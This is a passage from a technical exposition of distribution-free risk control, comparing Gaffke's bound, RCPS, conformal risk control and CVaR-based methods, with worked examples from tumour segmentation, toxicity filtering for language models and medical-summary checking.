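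Vlassis and Thomas proved the conjecture in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (July 2026). If the observations are independent and nonnegative and each has a mean of at most 1, then K is at or below any level δ with probability at most δ. Later that month, Fu and colleagues published a computer-checked version of the proof.

This makes the rule a special case of RCPS in which the upper confidence bound is the level that L⁺ stays below with probability 1 − δ. The monotonicity argument for RCPS then shows that the deployed risk exceeds the tolerance for at most a fraction 1 − β of calibration sets. The user has to choose β before looking at the losses, as with any such guarantee.

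The calibration cases can come from different distributions, but each must have an expected loss of at least α at the critical threshold, where the true risk is α. A set that mixes easy cases from one scanner with hard cases from another can violate this condition. The cases must also be independent, but Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, point out an exception for cases that are independent once some shared random factor is known. By de Finetti's theorem, this exception covers every exchangeable sequence of cases that can continue indefinitely, provided that the deployed risk means the long-run loss in that particular sequence.

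### How tight the bound is

For losses of 0 and 1, Gaffke's bound equals the exact binomial bound. For graded losses, it improves on the betting bound, which was the earlier recommendation. If every image has a loss of 0.05, Gaffke's bound falls below 0.1 after 43 images, compared with 48 for the betting bound and 461 for Hoeffding's. For the nine tumour images at λ = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, Gaffke's bound is 0.32 and Hoeffding's is 0.46.

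Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared two-sided 95 per cent confidence intervals for the mean of data that take the values 0, ½ and 1. Abraham listed every possible outcome for each of 3,321 distributions instead of simulating. The table gives the lowest coverage (the probability that the interval contains the true mean) over these distributions, and the average width.

| Interval | Lowest coverage, n = 10 | Lowest coverage, n = 30 | Average width, n = 10 | Average width, n = 30 |
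|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Betting | 98.2% | 94.6% | 0.592 | 0.323 |
| Hoeffding | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| Student's t | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.451 | 0.251 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.377 | 0.234 |

The betting figure is just below 95 per cent because of approximations in the calculation. Gaffke's interval was 17 to 20 per cent narrower than the betting interval and was the narrowest of those that achieved their stated coverage. The Bayesian interval used a standard prior, and for some distributions it almost never contained the true mean. This is a good reason not to treat the guarantee of Snell and Griffiths' rule as a benefit of Bayesian methods in general.

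Ming and colleagues proved that, as the sample grows, the width of Gaffke's interval approaches that of the textbook normal approximation, which lacks Gaffke's finite-sample guarantee. For an upper bound at δ = 0.1, the margin above the mean loss is then about 1.28σ/√n, compared with 2.15σ/√n for betting. With 1,000 images whose losses vary as much as those in the polyp experiment, the margins are roughly 0.011 for Gaffke's bound, 0.016 for betting and 0.034 for Hoeffding.

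In simulations with other distributions, Ming and colleagues also found that Gaffke's interval was the shortest in every setting they tried. Austern and Mackey's interval approaches the same width in large samples, but it was 1.18 to 4.4 times as wide at the sample sizes tested. The 4.4 figure is probably too high, because the experiment computed Austern and Mackey's intervals on a coarse grid, which tended to widen them.

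The bound has no simple formula. Snell and Griffiths estimated the probabilities from 1,000 random sets of weights. Near β = 0.95, their estimates have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the rule may actually operate at 94 or 96 per cent. Abraham's software computes the bound to about twelve decimal places, usually in less than a millisecond when the data take only a few values.

### Can the test be improved?

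Ming and colleagues show that Gaffke's test is inadmissible for any sample of two or more observations, meaning that another valid test never gives a larger p-value and sometimes gives a smaller one. For two observations, they found the only admissible test that improves on Gaffke's. It lowers the p-value by at most about 0.05. If the observations are ½ and 2, for example, the p-value falls from 0.667 to 0.618.

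For three or more observations, the improvement applies only when all but at most two of the X values equal exactly 1. In a calibration set, this means that all but at most two of the losses would have to equal the tolerance exactly, which practically never happens. The result does not rule out a better bound, but it does not yet provide one a hospital could use.

*On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (Bissias and Learned-Miller, 2026) proves that a valid bound can be tighter than Gaffke's only if it ranks samples (here, calibration sets) in a different order. This is consistent with inadmissibility, because the improved tests change the ranking.

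Other tests allow some dependence between cases. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, require only that each X has an expected value of at most 1 given all the others. They study a likelihood-ratio test and a new generalization of the binomial test, and prove that one can use the smaller of the two p-values without correction. The likelihood-ratio test is never more powerful than Gaffke's on the same data, so it is mainly useful when independence is in doubt.

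Ming and colleagues used SymPol, another test that is valid under the weaker condition, to measure how much this robustness can reduce a test's power. They drew 30 observations from an exponential distribution whose mean was 20 per cent too high. Gaffke's test detected the excess in 19 per cent of trials and SymPol in 9 per cent.

### A ceiling on CRC's exceedance frequency

A guarantee on the average alone hardly limits how often a method exceeds its tolerance. For CRC, however, L⁺ gives a limit that holds for every distribution of bounded losses. The argument combines Gaffke's test with a theorem from geometry.

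Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex body in n dimensions leaves at least (n/(n+1))ⁿ of the volume on each side. For a triangle, this is 4/9. The n + 1 Dirichlet weights are the coordinates of a random point in a simplex, the n-dimensional version of a triangle, and the probability that the point falls in any region is that region's share of the volume. At the centre of gravity, all the weights equal 1/(n+1) and L⁺ equals its mean.

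The condition L⁺ = α cuts the simplex in two. If the mean of L⁺ is at most α, the centre lies on the side where L⁺ ≤ α, or on the cut itself, so this side contains at least the share that Grünbaum's theorem guarantees:

P(L⁺ ≤ α) ≥ (n/(n+1))ⁿ

Any threshold that satisfies the CRC rule also satisfies Snell and Griffiths' rule with β = (n/(n+1))ⁿ. For the nine tumour images, this β is 38.7 per cent, and the actual probability at CRC's threshold was 59.6 per cent.

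By the theorem of Vlassis and Thomas, Snell and Griffiths' rule exceeds the tolerance with probability at most 1 − β when the cases are independent draws. CRC never picks a lower threshold than that rule does at this β, so it cannot exceed the tolerance more often:

P(R(λ̂) > α) ≤ 1 − (n/(n+1))ⁿ

The right-hand side is 61.3 per cent for 9 cases and 63.0 per cent for 100. It rises towards 1 − 1/e, or 63.2 per cent, but never reaches it. CRC therefore keeps the deployed risk within the tolerance for more than 36.7 per cent of calibration sets, however the losses are distributed.

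This ceiling rests on a theorem about sums of independent nonnegative variables, which the computer scientist Uriel Feige first conjectured. The CRC rule requires the X values to sum to at least n + 1. In *On Feige's conjecture*, Nie and Wei (2026) prove that n independent nonnegative variables with mean 1 sum to less than n + 1 with probability at least (n/(n+1))ⁿ. Fu and colleagues proved the same result independently, and both groups used OpenAI models to find the proof, which combines Gaffke's test with Grünbaum's inequality. For identically distributed variables, *A short proof of Feige's conjecture for identically distributed random variables* (2025) had already established the limit of 1/e by a different method. The 63.2 per cent ceiling therefore does not depend on Gaffke's test in the usual case, where all calibration cases come from one population.

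CRC can reach the ceiling, but only at tolerances that few people would choose. With nine cases, it does so when the tolerance is 0.9 and each loss at the critical threshold is 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. The CRC rule then requires the nine losses to sum to at most 8, which happens whenever at least one case has no loss. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61.3 per cent. In general, if losses lie between 0 and B, this worst case requires a tolerance of at least nB/(n+1). At a tolerance of 0.1, the exceedance frequencies computed earlier for 0–1 losses were all below one half, so the ceiling is probably far from tight for ordinary uses.

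It also does not limit the size of the excess. A version of the theorem by Fu and colleagues covers larger excesses, but with a tolerance of 0.1 and many cases it still allows a deployed risk above 0.2 in up to 59 per cent of calibrations, whereas Markov's inequality gives a limit of 50 per cent. The theorem is weak because it assumes only that losses have a maximum, so they can be very negative. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a much tighter bound for large calibration sets. With 1,000 cases and a tolerance of 0.1, it shows that CRC's deployed risk exceeds 0.15 in at most 0.6 per cent of calibrations.

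## How can large losses on single cases be limited?

RCPS and Gaffke's bound protect a hospital against an unlucky calibration set, but they still bound the mean loss over patients. To limit the losses of the worst-served patients, the hospital has to calibrate to a measure that depends on the largest losses.

### Two measures of the tail

Write Q(p) for the smallest level that at least a share p of losses do not exceed. A hospital that cares about the worst share q of its patients can limit the loss at which that share begins, which is a quantile, or the mean loss within it, which is the CVaR:

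VaR(q) = Q(1 − q)

CVaR(q) = (1/q) ∫ Q(p) dp, with p running from 1 − q to 1

VaR stands for value at risk, the finance term for the quantile. Many papers give the level as β = 1 − q, so their CVaR at 0.9 is the mean over the worst tenth. The table gives both measures for the two predictors with equal means from the earlier section.

| Predictor | Mean loss | VaR(0.1) | VaR(0.05) | CVaR(0.2) | CVaR(0.1) |
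|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a tenth of every tumour | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Misses one tumour in ten entirely | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

At q = 0.1 the second predictor has the lower quantile, because exactly one tenth of its losses are above 0 and the quantile does not depend on how far above they are. At q = 0.05 its quantile jumps to 1. The CVaR averages the losses in the tail, so it changes gradually with q, and it is never below the quantile or the mean.

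For nonnegative losses, the CVaR is at most the mean divided by q, because the worst fraction q of cases cannot account for more than the total loss. A mean of 0.1 therefore allows a CVaR(0.1) of 1, the worst possible value. A hospital that wanted to keep CVaR(0.1) at or below 0.2 by controlling only the mean would need to set the tolerance for the mean at 0.02.

### Counting the losses above a cut-off

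The easiest measure to control is the quantile. If CRC counts each loss above a cut-off t as 1 and every other loss as 0, it can keep the probability that the next loss exceeds t at or below q. This is the same as keeping VaR(q) at or below t. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest this for users who would rather not choose a failure probability δ.

Not choosing δ has the same effect here as it does for miss rates. If no two images need exactly the same threshold to bring their loss down to t, the share of future patients with a loss above t follows the same Beta distribution as the miss rate in split conformal prediction. At q = 0.1, this share therefore exceeds q after nearly half of calibrations. A hospital that wants a high-probability guarantee can apply the exact binomial bound to the same zeros and ones, but this takes much more data for rarer failures. At q = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the binomial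 bound needs at least 230 images, none with a loss above t, while CRC needs 99.

A limit on how often the loss exceeds a cut-off treats a loss just above the cut-off like a total miss. Suppose the loss may exceed t = 0.25 in at most a fraction q = 0.1 of cases. A predictor that misses 9 per cent of tumours entirely and marks the rest in full meets this limit, although its CVaR(0.1) is 0.9. A predictor that misses 26 per cent of the tumour in 11 per cent of patients, and nothing in the others, does not meet it, although its CVaR(0.1) is only 0.26 and most doctors would prefer it.

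Using several cut-offs for the loss helps. For example, a hospital could require that at most 10 per cent of losses exceed 0.25 and at most 1 per cent exceed 0.9. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the hospital can run CRC once for each requirement and use the largest of the resulting thresholds. Raising the threshold never increases a loss, so every requirement then holds on average over calibration sets.

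### Bounding the whole distribution

A limit at every cut-off would bound the whole distribution of losses, and therefore its mean, quantiles and CVaR. In Quantile Risk Control, Snell and colleagues construct such a limit, which holds with probability 1 − δ over calibration sets. They use the previous section's curve of sorted future losses, whose height at position p is Q(p).

If the losses are continuous, the share of future losses at or below the i-th smallest calibration loss follows the Beta distribution with parameters i and n + 1 − i, whatever the population. The method computes numbers b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this share is at least bᵢ for every i at once. When this holds, the curve is no higher than the i-th smallest calibration loss up to position bᵢ. The calibration losses give no bound beyond bₙ, so the method uses the maximum loss B there. Together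 these bounds form a step function that lies on or above the whole curve, and its mean height over the last stretch of length q is an upper confidence bound for CVaR(q).

How tight this is depends on the numbers bᵢ, especially the last few. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about sample distributions, gives the same margin everywhere:

bᵢ = i/n − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 images and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.034, so the worst 3.4 per cent of images are assigned the maximum loss. They make up about a third of the worst tenth, so the bound on CVaR(0.1) is at least 0.34, even if the predictor misses nothing on any calibration image. In that case, the binomial bound is much tighter. If none of the 1,000 images has any loss, then with the same confidence at most 0.23 per cent of future images have one, and CVaR(0.1) is at most 0.023.

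Snell and colleagues therefore prefer a construction based on the Berk–Jones statistic. It uses the separate Beta distribution of each share, which makes the margins much smaller near the ends of the line. For the CVaR, they also drop the requirements on positions outside the tail, so that none of the failure probability goes to parts of the curve that do not affect the CVaR.

With a bound on the whole curve, a hospital can calibrate for the CVaR and later report the 95 per cent quantile to a regulator under the same guarantee. But a bound that must hold for every measure is usually more cautious than it needs to be for any one of them.

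*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds one chosen measure, here the CVaR. The n calibration losses divide the range from 0 to B into n + 1 bins, and the losses of the next m patients fall into these bins. If all the losses are independent draws from one continuous distribution, every possible set of bin counts for the m losses is equally likely. The method draws many sets of counts at random, raises each future loss to the top of its bin, and computes the CVaR each time. The upper confidence bound is the 1 − δ quantile of these results.

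This resembles the previous section's random staircase, but with a finite number of future patients. When m is very large, it gives Gaffke's bound for the mean loss, and like that bound, it is not obviously valid. Shi and colleagues state a finite-sample guarantee for all weighted averages of quantiles, including the CVaR, and their experiments are consistent with it.

In each of 1,000 trials, they calibrated PraNet on 200 polyp images and tested it on 500. They aimed to keep CVaR(0.2) within a limit of 0.4 in 90 per cent of trials. The Berk–Jones version of Quantile Risk Control met the limit every time, but its CVaR on the test images averaged only about 0.08. The new method met the limit in 93.5 per cent of trials, with an average gap of 0.12 between the CVaR and the limit, and its marked regions were less than half as large. On MS-COCO, the new method reduced the average label set from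 6.8 to 3.3 labels and met the limit in 95.9 per cent of trials.

### Turning the CVaR into a mean

The third approach turns the CVaR into an ordinary mean, so that CRC and RCPS can control it without a bound on the whole distribution. It relies on a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. Write (L − t)₊ for the amount by which a loss exceeds the cut-off t, or zero if it does not. Then

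CVaR(q) = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / q }

Raising t by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second by P(L > t)/q times that amount. For a continuous distribution, the two changes cancel when P(L > t) = q, so the best cut-off is the quantile VaR(q). At this cut-off, the second term is the average amount by which the worst fraction q of losses exceeds the quantile. Adding t gives the mean of those losses.

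For any other t, the expression is at least as large as the CVaR, so keeping it at or below α is enough. If t is fixed in advance, the expression is the mean of a transformed loss,

t + (L − t)₊ / q

which has a known maximum and never rises with the threshold. *Conformal Risk Training* applies CRC to it, and so controls the CVaR on average over calibration sets. This settled a question that Angelopoulos and colleagues had left open in 2022, when they knew how to control a quantile in this way but not the CVaR.

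The nine tumour images show why the choice of t matters. Suppose the hospital wants a mean loss of at most 0.55 over the worst third of patients. This is a loose limit, but nine images cannot support a much stricter one. With t = 0, the transformed loss is three times the original, and the CRC figure at λ = 0.7 is 3 × 0.195 = 0.585, which is too high, so λ̂ = 0.9. With t = 0.1, only images 3 and 6 exceed the cut-off at λ = 0.7, by 0.05 and 0.40, and the imaginary image exceeds it by 0.90. The figure is

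0.1 + 3 × (0.05 + 0.40 + 0.90) / 10 = 0.505

so λ̂ = 0.7. The three largest calibration losses at this threshold have a mean of only 0.25. More than half of the figure comes from the imaginary image, because dividing by q also magnifies the imaginary loss.

This magnification raises the minimum size of the calibration set. With a tolerance of 0.2 and a maximum loss of 1, CRC needs at least 4 images to control the mean. To control CVaR(0.1), it needs at least 49 if t = 0 and 89 if t = 0.1, even if no calibration loss exceeds t. A cut-off near the quantile is therefore best for a large calibration set, but a small set may have too few images to use one.

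The guarantee requires t to be independent of the calibration losses. *Conformal Risk Training* recommends choosing t on separate data, which may be the training set. A bad choice of t makes the predictor more cautious than necessary but does not invalidate the guarantee.

Controlling the CVaR also allows some losses to rise with the setting while others fall, as long as no loss exceeds t at the safest setting. A loss that falls as the setting becomes riskier never exceeds t, so only the rising losses can add to the excess over t. This could suit trading decisions, where a bigger stake increases both the gains on good days and the losses on bad days.

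*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) extends CRC to spectral risk measures, such as the CVaR. These are averages of quantiles in which larger losses get at least as much weight as smaller ones. Eom and Ersal write such a measure as a weighted mean in which the weight of a loss depends on its rank in the population. The true ranks are unknown and are estimated from separate data, so the method's validity depends on a good estimate of the loss distribution, whereas *Conformal Risk Training* is valid for any fixed t. Eom and Ersal check the result in simulations of vehicles avoiding obstacles.

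### An average limit on the CVaR

If a hospital controls the CVaR only on average over calibration sets, the CVaR of the predictor it deploys can still exceed the target. That CVaR depends on λ̂, so it varies between calibration sets, just as the deployed risk does.

Huang and colleagues measured this in the polyp experiment. In each of 1,000 trials, they randomly split the images into 200 to choose t, 800 to calibrate and 781 to test. They wanted at least 80 per cent of calibrations to meet a tolerance of 0.2.

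They controlled two tail measures. One was CVaR(0.1). The other was the entropic risk, which gives large losses exponentially more weight:

(1/3) ln E[exp(3L)]

Like the CVaR, the entropic risk is the minimum over t of the mean of a transformed loss. It is 0.1 for the predictor that misses a tenth of every tumour and 0.36 for the one that misses one tumour in ten entirely. The second predictor has a CVaR(0.1) of 1, so a tolerance of 0.2 is much less strict for the entropic risk than for the CVaR.

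The average method came from *Conformal Risk Training*. The high-probability method was OCE-RCPS, which applies RCPS with the betting bound to the transformed loss. The relative size in the table is the area of the marked region divided by the area of the true polyp.

| Measure | Method | Trials within the tolerance | Median relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR(0.1) | Average | 65% | 7.98 |
| CVaR(0.1) | High-probability | 83% | 8.45 |
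| Entropic risk | Average | 58% | 1.74 |
| Entropic risk | High-probability | 93% | 2.74 |

The average method's failure rates, 35 and 42 per cent, are a little below the nearly 50 per cent typical of CRC for mean losses, probably in part because of the imaginary worst case. For the CVaR, the worst case has a transformed loss between 8 and 10 if t is between 0 and 0.2. Divided by 801, this loss uses up about 0.01 of the tolerance. For the entropic risk, with t near 0.2, the worst case uses up only about 0.004, which fits the higher failure rate.

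In a second experiment, with a tolerance of 0.4 for CVaR(0.1), Huang and colleagues raised the target from 60 to 90 per cent. The high-probability method met every target by marking larger regions. The average method stayed at around 60 per cent because it has no setting for the target.

The high-probability guarantee enlarged the median region by 6 per cent for the CVaR, compared with 57 per cent for the entropic risk. But both CVaR methods marked about eight times the area of the polyp, so the strictness of the tail limit affected the size of the region far more than the type of guarantee did. A doctor may find a region that large of little use.

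The percentages are approximate, because the worst tenth of 781 test images is only 78 images. As with the mean, errors from the test set tend to push the measured frequencies towards one half. A tighter bound might also reduce the drawback. Gaffke's bound would also apply to the transformed loss, which is an ordinary bounded loss once t is fixed.

### Toxic answers from language models

A language model may give harmless answers to almost every prompt and very offensive ones to a few, so the mean toxicity of its answers is a poor measure of the harm it does. Chen and colleagues control the tail by accepting only candidate answers that an automatic scorer rates below a toxicity cut-off. Human ratings are the standard for judging toxicity, but they are too expensive to collect for every new answer, so the method uses human ratings on the calibration prompts to set the cut-off.

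The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the accepted candidates, or zero if the filter rejects all of them. Lowering the cut-off can only remove candidates, so the loss never rises as the filter becomes stricter. No accepted answer is rated worse than this loss, so the system may show the user any of them. In use, the system generates answers until one passes, and the expected number of attempts measures how much generation a strict filter requires.

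To choose the cut-off, the method computes the CVaR of the calibration losses and adds a multiple of its estimated standard error:

upper bound = CVaR of the calibration losses + z × s / (q√n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the losses after raising every loss below the quantile to that quantile, and z is a normal quantile, 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. The RCPS rule then selects the least strict cut-off that keeps the bound within the tolerance. Because the bound is specific to the CVaR, it is less conservative than a bound on the whole distribution. But it relies on a normal approximation that becomes exact only as the number of prompts tends to infinity.

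Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to lead models to produce toxic language. LLaMA 2 7B, Meta's language model, generated 40 answers to each prompt, and a filter for quality and variety kept at most 32. Instead of human ratings, they used scores from Detoxify, a program that rates toxicity. For the automatic scorer, they used versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on the retrained version.

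The toxicity was concentrated in a minority of answers. With the most toxic 1 per cent of answers removed, the CVaR was still about 0.81. Removing 10 per cent lowered it to about 0.36, and removing 20 per cent to about 0.14.

The experiment used 60 per cent of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. Tolerances ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, with a confidence of 95 per cent, and the tail was the worst half, quarter or tenth of prompts. The new bound and the two versions of Quantile Risk Control kept the average CVaR on the test prompts within the tolerance. With the new bound, the average CVaR was closest to the tolerance and each accepted answer took the fewest attempts. Its advantage was larger for narrower tails. A scorer that agreed better with the simulated human ratings also reduced the number of attempts.

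These results support the method for large calibration sets, since the worst tenth of 6,000 prompts contains 600. They are weaker evidence for small sets. Shi and colleagues tried the same bound with 200 calibration cases and the worst fifth, so only 40 losses determined the estimate. It met the limit in about 84 per cent of trials on each of three tasks, short of the 90 per cent target. The experiment with 6,000 prompts also provides little evidence about real raters, who disagree with one another and may react to answers that no automatic scorer flags as offensive.

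Users' prompts also change over time, so a fixed cut-off may become too loose or too strict. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, adjust the filter after every answer. They make it stricter if the transformed loss t + (L − t)₊/q is above the tolerance and looser if the loss is below, and they also update t. For any sequence of bounded losses, even one that an adversary chooses, the CVaR of the first T losses is at most α plus a constant divided by √T.

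They tested this with Llama 3.2-3B, a tolerance of 0.1 and the worst 15 per cent of answers. The adaptive filter kept the CVaR close to 0.1, even when the stream of answers became more toxic over time. A fixed cut-off, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples with the 2025 method, kept the CVaR far below 0.1 by rejecting many more answers than necessary. However, the adaptive filter needs the true loss after each answer, which is expensive if people supply the ratings. Its guarantee also covers only the sequence as a whole, so a short run of very toxic answers is still possible.

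### Losses concentrated in one group

A limit on the CVaR also protects groups of patients. The worst share q of cases has the highest mean loss of any set that size, so the mean loss in any group that makes up at least a share q of patients cannot exceed CVaR(q). Nobody has to identify the group in advance. A limit on the overall mean gives much weaker protection. *ReCIRC* (Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of CRC on polyp images with a tolerance of 0.1. The mean risk was 0.092, but among five groups formed by the model's uncertainty, the worst had a risk of 0.394. If the five groups were equally large, that group accounted for about 86 per cent of the total loss.

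Their remedy gives each image its own threshold. A second model predicts how the expected loss on an image falls as the threshold rises, and the method picks the threshold at which the predicted loss equals a target shared by all images. CRC then calibrates this target, so the average guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor. The risk in the worst group fell to 0.109, while the average marked area grew by 45 per cent. On a letter-recognition task, the worst group's risk also fell, from 0.286 to 0.185, but the average set shrank from 3.1 letters to 2.2. Only the overall average has a distribution-free guarantee, and the protection of each group depends on the second model's accuracy. The impossibility result of Barber, Candès and colleagues rules out a useful distribution-free guarantee that holds for each input individually.

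## When is an average guarantee enough?

An average guarantee suits a user who bears the total loss of many separately calibrated predictors, but it is a poor fit for a user with one predictor and a firm limit on its risk. The other arguments for an average guarantee concern the amount of data, the downsides of caution and the assumptions behind the proof.

### The case for the average

If every missed tumour does the same harm, the total harm across m patients is proportional to the sum of their losses, and the expected sum is at most mα. This holds even though all m patients share one λ̂, because the expected sum equals the sum of the expected losses even when the losses depend on one another. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026), which calibrates decisions about when to trust a model's output, notes that a limit on the expected loss per case also limits the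 total over many cases.

An average guarantee can be enough even when costs are not exactly linear in the deployed risk. Suppose that costs grow with the square of the risk, that every loss is 0 or 1, and that the tolerance is 0.1. With 99 calibration cases, the expected square is 0.0109 instead of 0.01, so the expected cost is 9 per cent above a budget based on the mean. With 999 cases, it is less than 1 per cent above. The average guarantee is not enough when a large penalty starts at a threshold. If a regulator withdraws any system with a miss rate above 0.15, a hospital with 99 calibration cases has a 6 per cent chance of losing its system, and the average guarantee gives no useful limit on that chance.

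A large calibration set makes the choice of guarantee less important. With about 10,000 cases, nearly half of all calibrations still exceed a tolerance of 0.1, but by only 0.002 on average. Most users don't know their acceptable risk that precisely. However, few hospitals have 10,000 outlined images.

CRC also doesn't require the user to choose a failure probability δ, which is convenient. But calibrations still fail, and a user who doesn't choose δ has to accept CRC's exceedance frequency, which is usually just under one half.

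The average guarantee leads to less unnecessary caution, though how much less depends on the size of the calibration set. *CARE*, the safety layer for medical summaries, tested one rule under both kinds of calibration. The rule shows a reviewer the sentences in a patient's record that seem important but missing from the summary. On doctor–patient dialogues, with 86 calibration documents, the high-probability version showed 15.9 sentences per document and the CRC version showed 11.0. On four other collections, with 350 calibration documents each, the high-probability version showed about 9 per cent more sentences than the CRC version on one and practically the same number on the other three.

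Finally, CRC's proof needs only exchangeable data, while the usual high-probability bounds need independent draws. This difference can matter when images are repeated. Suppose the hospital with ten identical images from each of 99 patients treats them as 990 independent cases, with a tolerance of 0.1. CRC allows 98 missed images, which means nine missed patients, and the mean miss rate for new patients is exactly 0.1. The binomial bound with δ = 0.1 allows 86 missed images, which means eight missed patients. The miss rate then exceeds the tolerance in 33 per cent of calibrations, although the hospital accepted only 10 per cent. If it had counted patients instead of images, the bound would have allowed five missed patients.

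An average guarantee requires only exchangeable data, not independent and identically distributed data. This advantage is limited, because high-probability bounds also hold for the long-run loss in any exchangeable sequence that can continue indefinitely. The changes that worry most users, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients, violate both assumptions.

### One threshold for everyone

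The linear argument has a serious gap because it limits only the expected total loss. The actual total may be far from that expectation, since everyone served by one deployment shares one threshold. Serving a million patients averages out the random variation between individual cases, but any random error in the threshold from calibration affects all of them and doesn't average out.

For losses of 0 and 1, the miss rate observed among m patients after one calibration has variance

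Var(R(λ̂)) + E[R(λ̂)(1 − R(λ̂))] / m

and only the second term shrinks as m grows. With 99 calibration cases and a tolerance of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.042 for 100 patients, 0.030 for 10,000 and still 0.030 for a million.

A hospital might calibrate once, while a vendor might serve 500 such hospitals, each treating 10,000 patients from the same population. The vendor can calibrate separately at each site, calibrate once on 99 cases and use that threshold everywhere, or pool the cases from all sites.

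| Arrangement | Patients | Standard deviation of the overall deployed risk | Chance that the overall risk is above 0.15 | Expected number of sites above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, 99 cases | 10,000 | 0.030 | 6% | 0.06 |
| 500 sites, 99 cases each | 5 million | 0.0013 | negligible | 30 |
| 500 sites, one threshold from 99 cases | 5 million | 0.030 | 6% | 30 (either none or all 500) |
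| 500 sites, one threshold from 49,500 cases | 5 million | 0.0013 | negligible | practically none |

With separate calibrations, the average guarantee is enough for the vendor, which can plan for 500,000 missed cases and expect to be within about 3 per cent of that number. But good results at some hospitals do not help patients at the others. About 232 hospitals have a miss rate above the tolerance, about 30 have one above 0.15, and the worst has one of about 0.21.

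A vendor that ships one threshold calibrated on 99 cases is in the same position as the single hospital, with 500 times as many patients. Pooling is the best arrangement here, but it depends on the sites having the same patient population. If some sites have harder cases, a pooled threshold may always be too low for them. Calibrating each site separately would correct for that, at least on average.

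Regular recalibration averages out the luck of the calibration sample over time instead of over sites. If the hospital calibrates once on 99 cases, it has a 34 per cent chance of a miss rate above 0.11 for the year. If it recalibrates every month on 99 fresh cases and treats the same number of patients each month, the chance falls to about 12 per cent. Reusing old cases weakens this effect because the thresholds are then no longer independent. But if the patient population doesn't change, the hospital would do better to calibrate on all the cases it has collected, since a larger set makes each month's threshold more accurate.

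### Matching the guarantee to the harm

A legal or safety limit usually applies to the system in use, not to an average over the systems that other calibration sets would have produced. If a regulator limits this device's miss rate to 0.1 and the hospital calibrates it using CRC with a tolerance of 0.1, the device will exceed the limit for nearly half of possible calibration sets. The hospital needs RCPS or Learn Then Test, with a δ that the regulator accepts.

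It could also run CRC with a stricter tolerance. With 1,000 cases and losses of 0 or 1, CRC at a tolerance of 0.088 allows 87 calibration misses, the same number as the binomial bound with α = δ = 0.1. So "8.8 per cent on average" and "at most 10 per cent, with 90 per cent probability" can describe the same predictor, though the regulator can use only the second statement.

A limit on the harm to one person calls for a tail measure, such as a cut-off on the loss or the CVaR. This case is easy to confuse with the previous one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which sets thresholds for monitors of language models, suggests the high-probability method when a single safety violation is serious and there are enough calibration data. That is good advice if "violation" means that a monitor's overall risk exceeds its limit. If it means one dangerous answer, the method helps only indirectly,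 by lowering the mean, and the user should choose a lower tolerance or control the tail.

An average guarantee suits a budget that covers many separate deployments. Users who have both a budget and a legal limit can calibrate a threshold for each requirement and use the higher one, as with several cut-offs.

### Two guarantees in one medical-summary system

*CARE* shows how much the definition of the loss matters. The system checks summaries written by a language model, Llama 3.3 70B in the main experiments. It flags sentences that the record may not support and shows reviewers important sentences from the record that the summary may have left out. GPT-5-mini scores each sentence, and the calibration uses error labels from GPT-5. The tolerance for both kinds of error is 0.15.

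The system uses CRC for hallucinations (unsupported sentences), so at most 15 per cent of documents contain a hallucination that it fails to flag, averaged over calibration sets. It uses Learn Then Test with δ = 0.05 for omissions. For at least 95 per cent of calibration sets, the system fails to show at most 15 per cent of a document's omissions, averaged over documents.

The omission guarantee is stronger than the hallucination guarantee with respect to the calibration set, but it says less about any single document. A document with one unflagged hallucination counts as a failure, whereas a document with one missed omission out of twenty has a loss of only 0.05. On the three collections with the longest documents, the mean share of omissions missed was between 7 and 10 per cent, yet 56 to 94 per cent of documents had at least one missed omission. On the dialogues, the mean share was 5.7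 per cent, but the 95th percentile was 50 per cent and the 99th was 100 per cent. A doctor would therefore be badly misled by reading "95 per cent confidence" as a statement about the document on the screen.

Over 100 random splits, the measured omission risk exceeded 0.15 in 4 per cent of splits for the dialogues and never for the other four collections. *CARE* does not report this frequency for hallucinations. With 350 calibration documents and continuous scores, it would be about 45 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because the mean hallucination risk was only 5.7 to 12.8 per cent. But this margin below the target seems to come from the scores, not the guarantee. Each score is an average of five votes worth 0, ½ or 1, so it can take only eleven values, and the threshold has to move in large steps. A comparison method that rejects whole summaries uses a finer score, the mean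 over all sentences. Under the same CRC rule, its mean risk was 14.6 to 15.0 per cent on every collection.

A hospital that uses such a system may want the high-probability guarantee for hallucinations too, since an invented drug dose is about as dangerous as an omitted one. With 350 documents and δ = 0.05, the binomial bound would allow 41 documents with an unflagged hallucination, compared with 51 under CRC.

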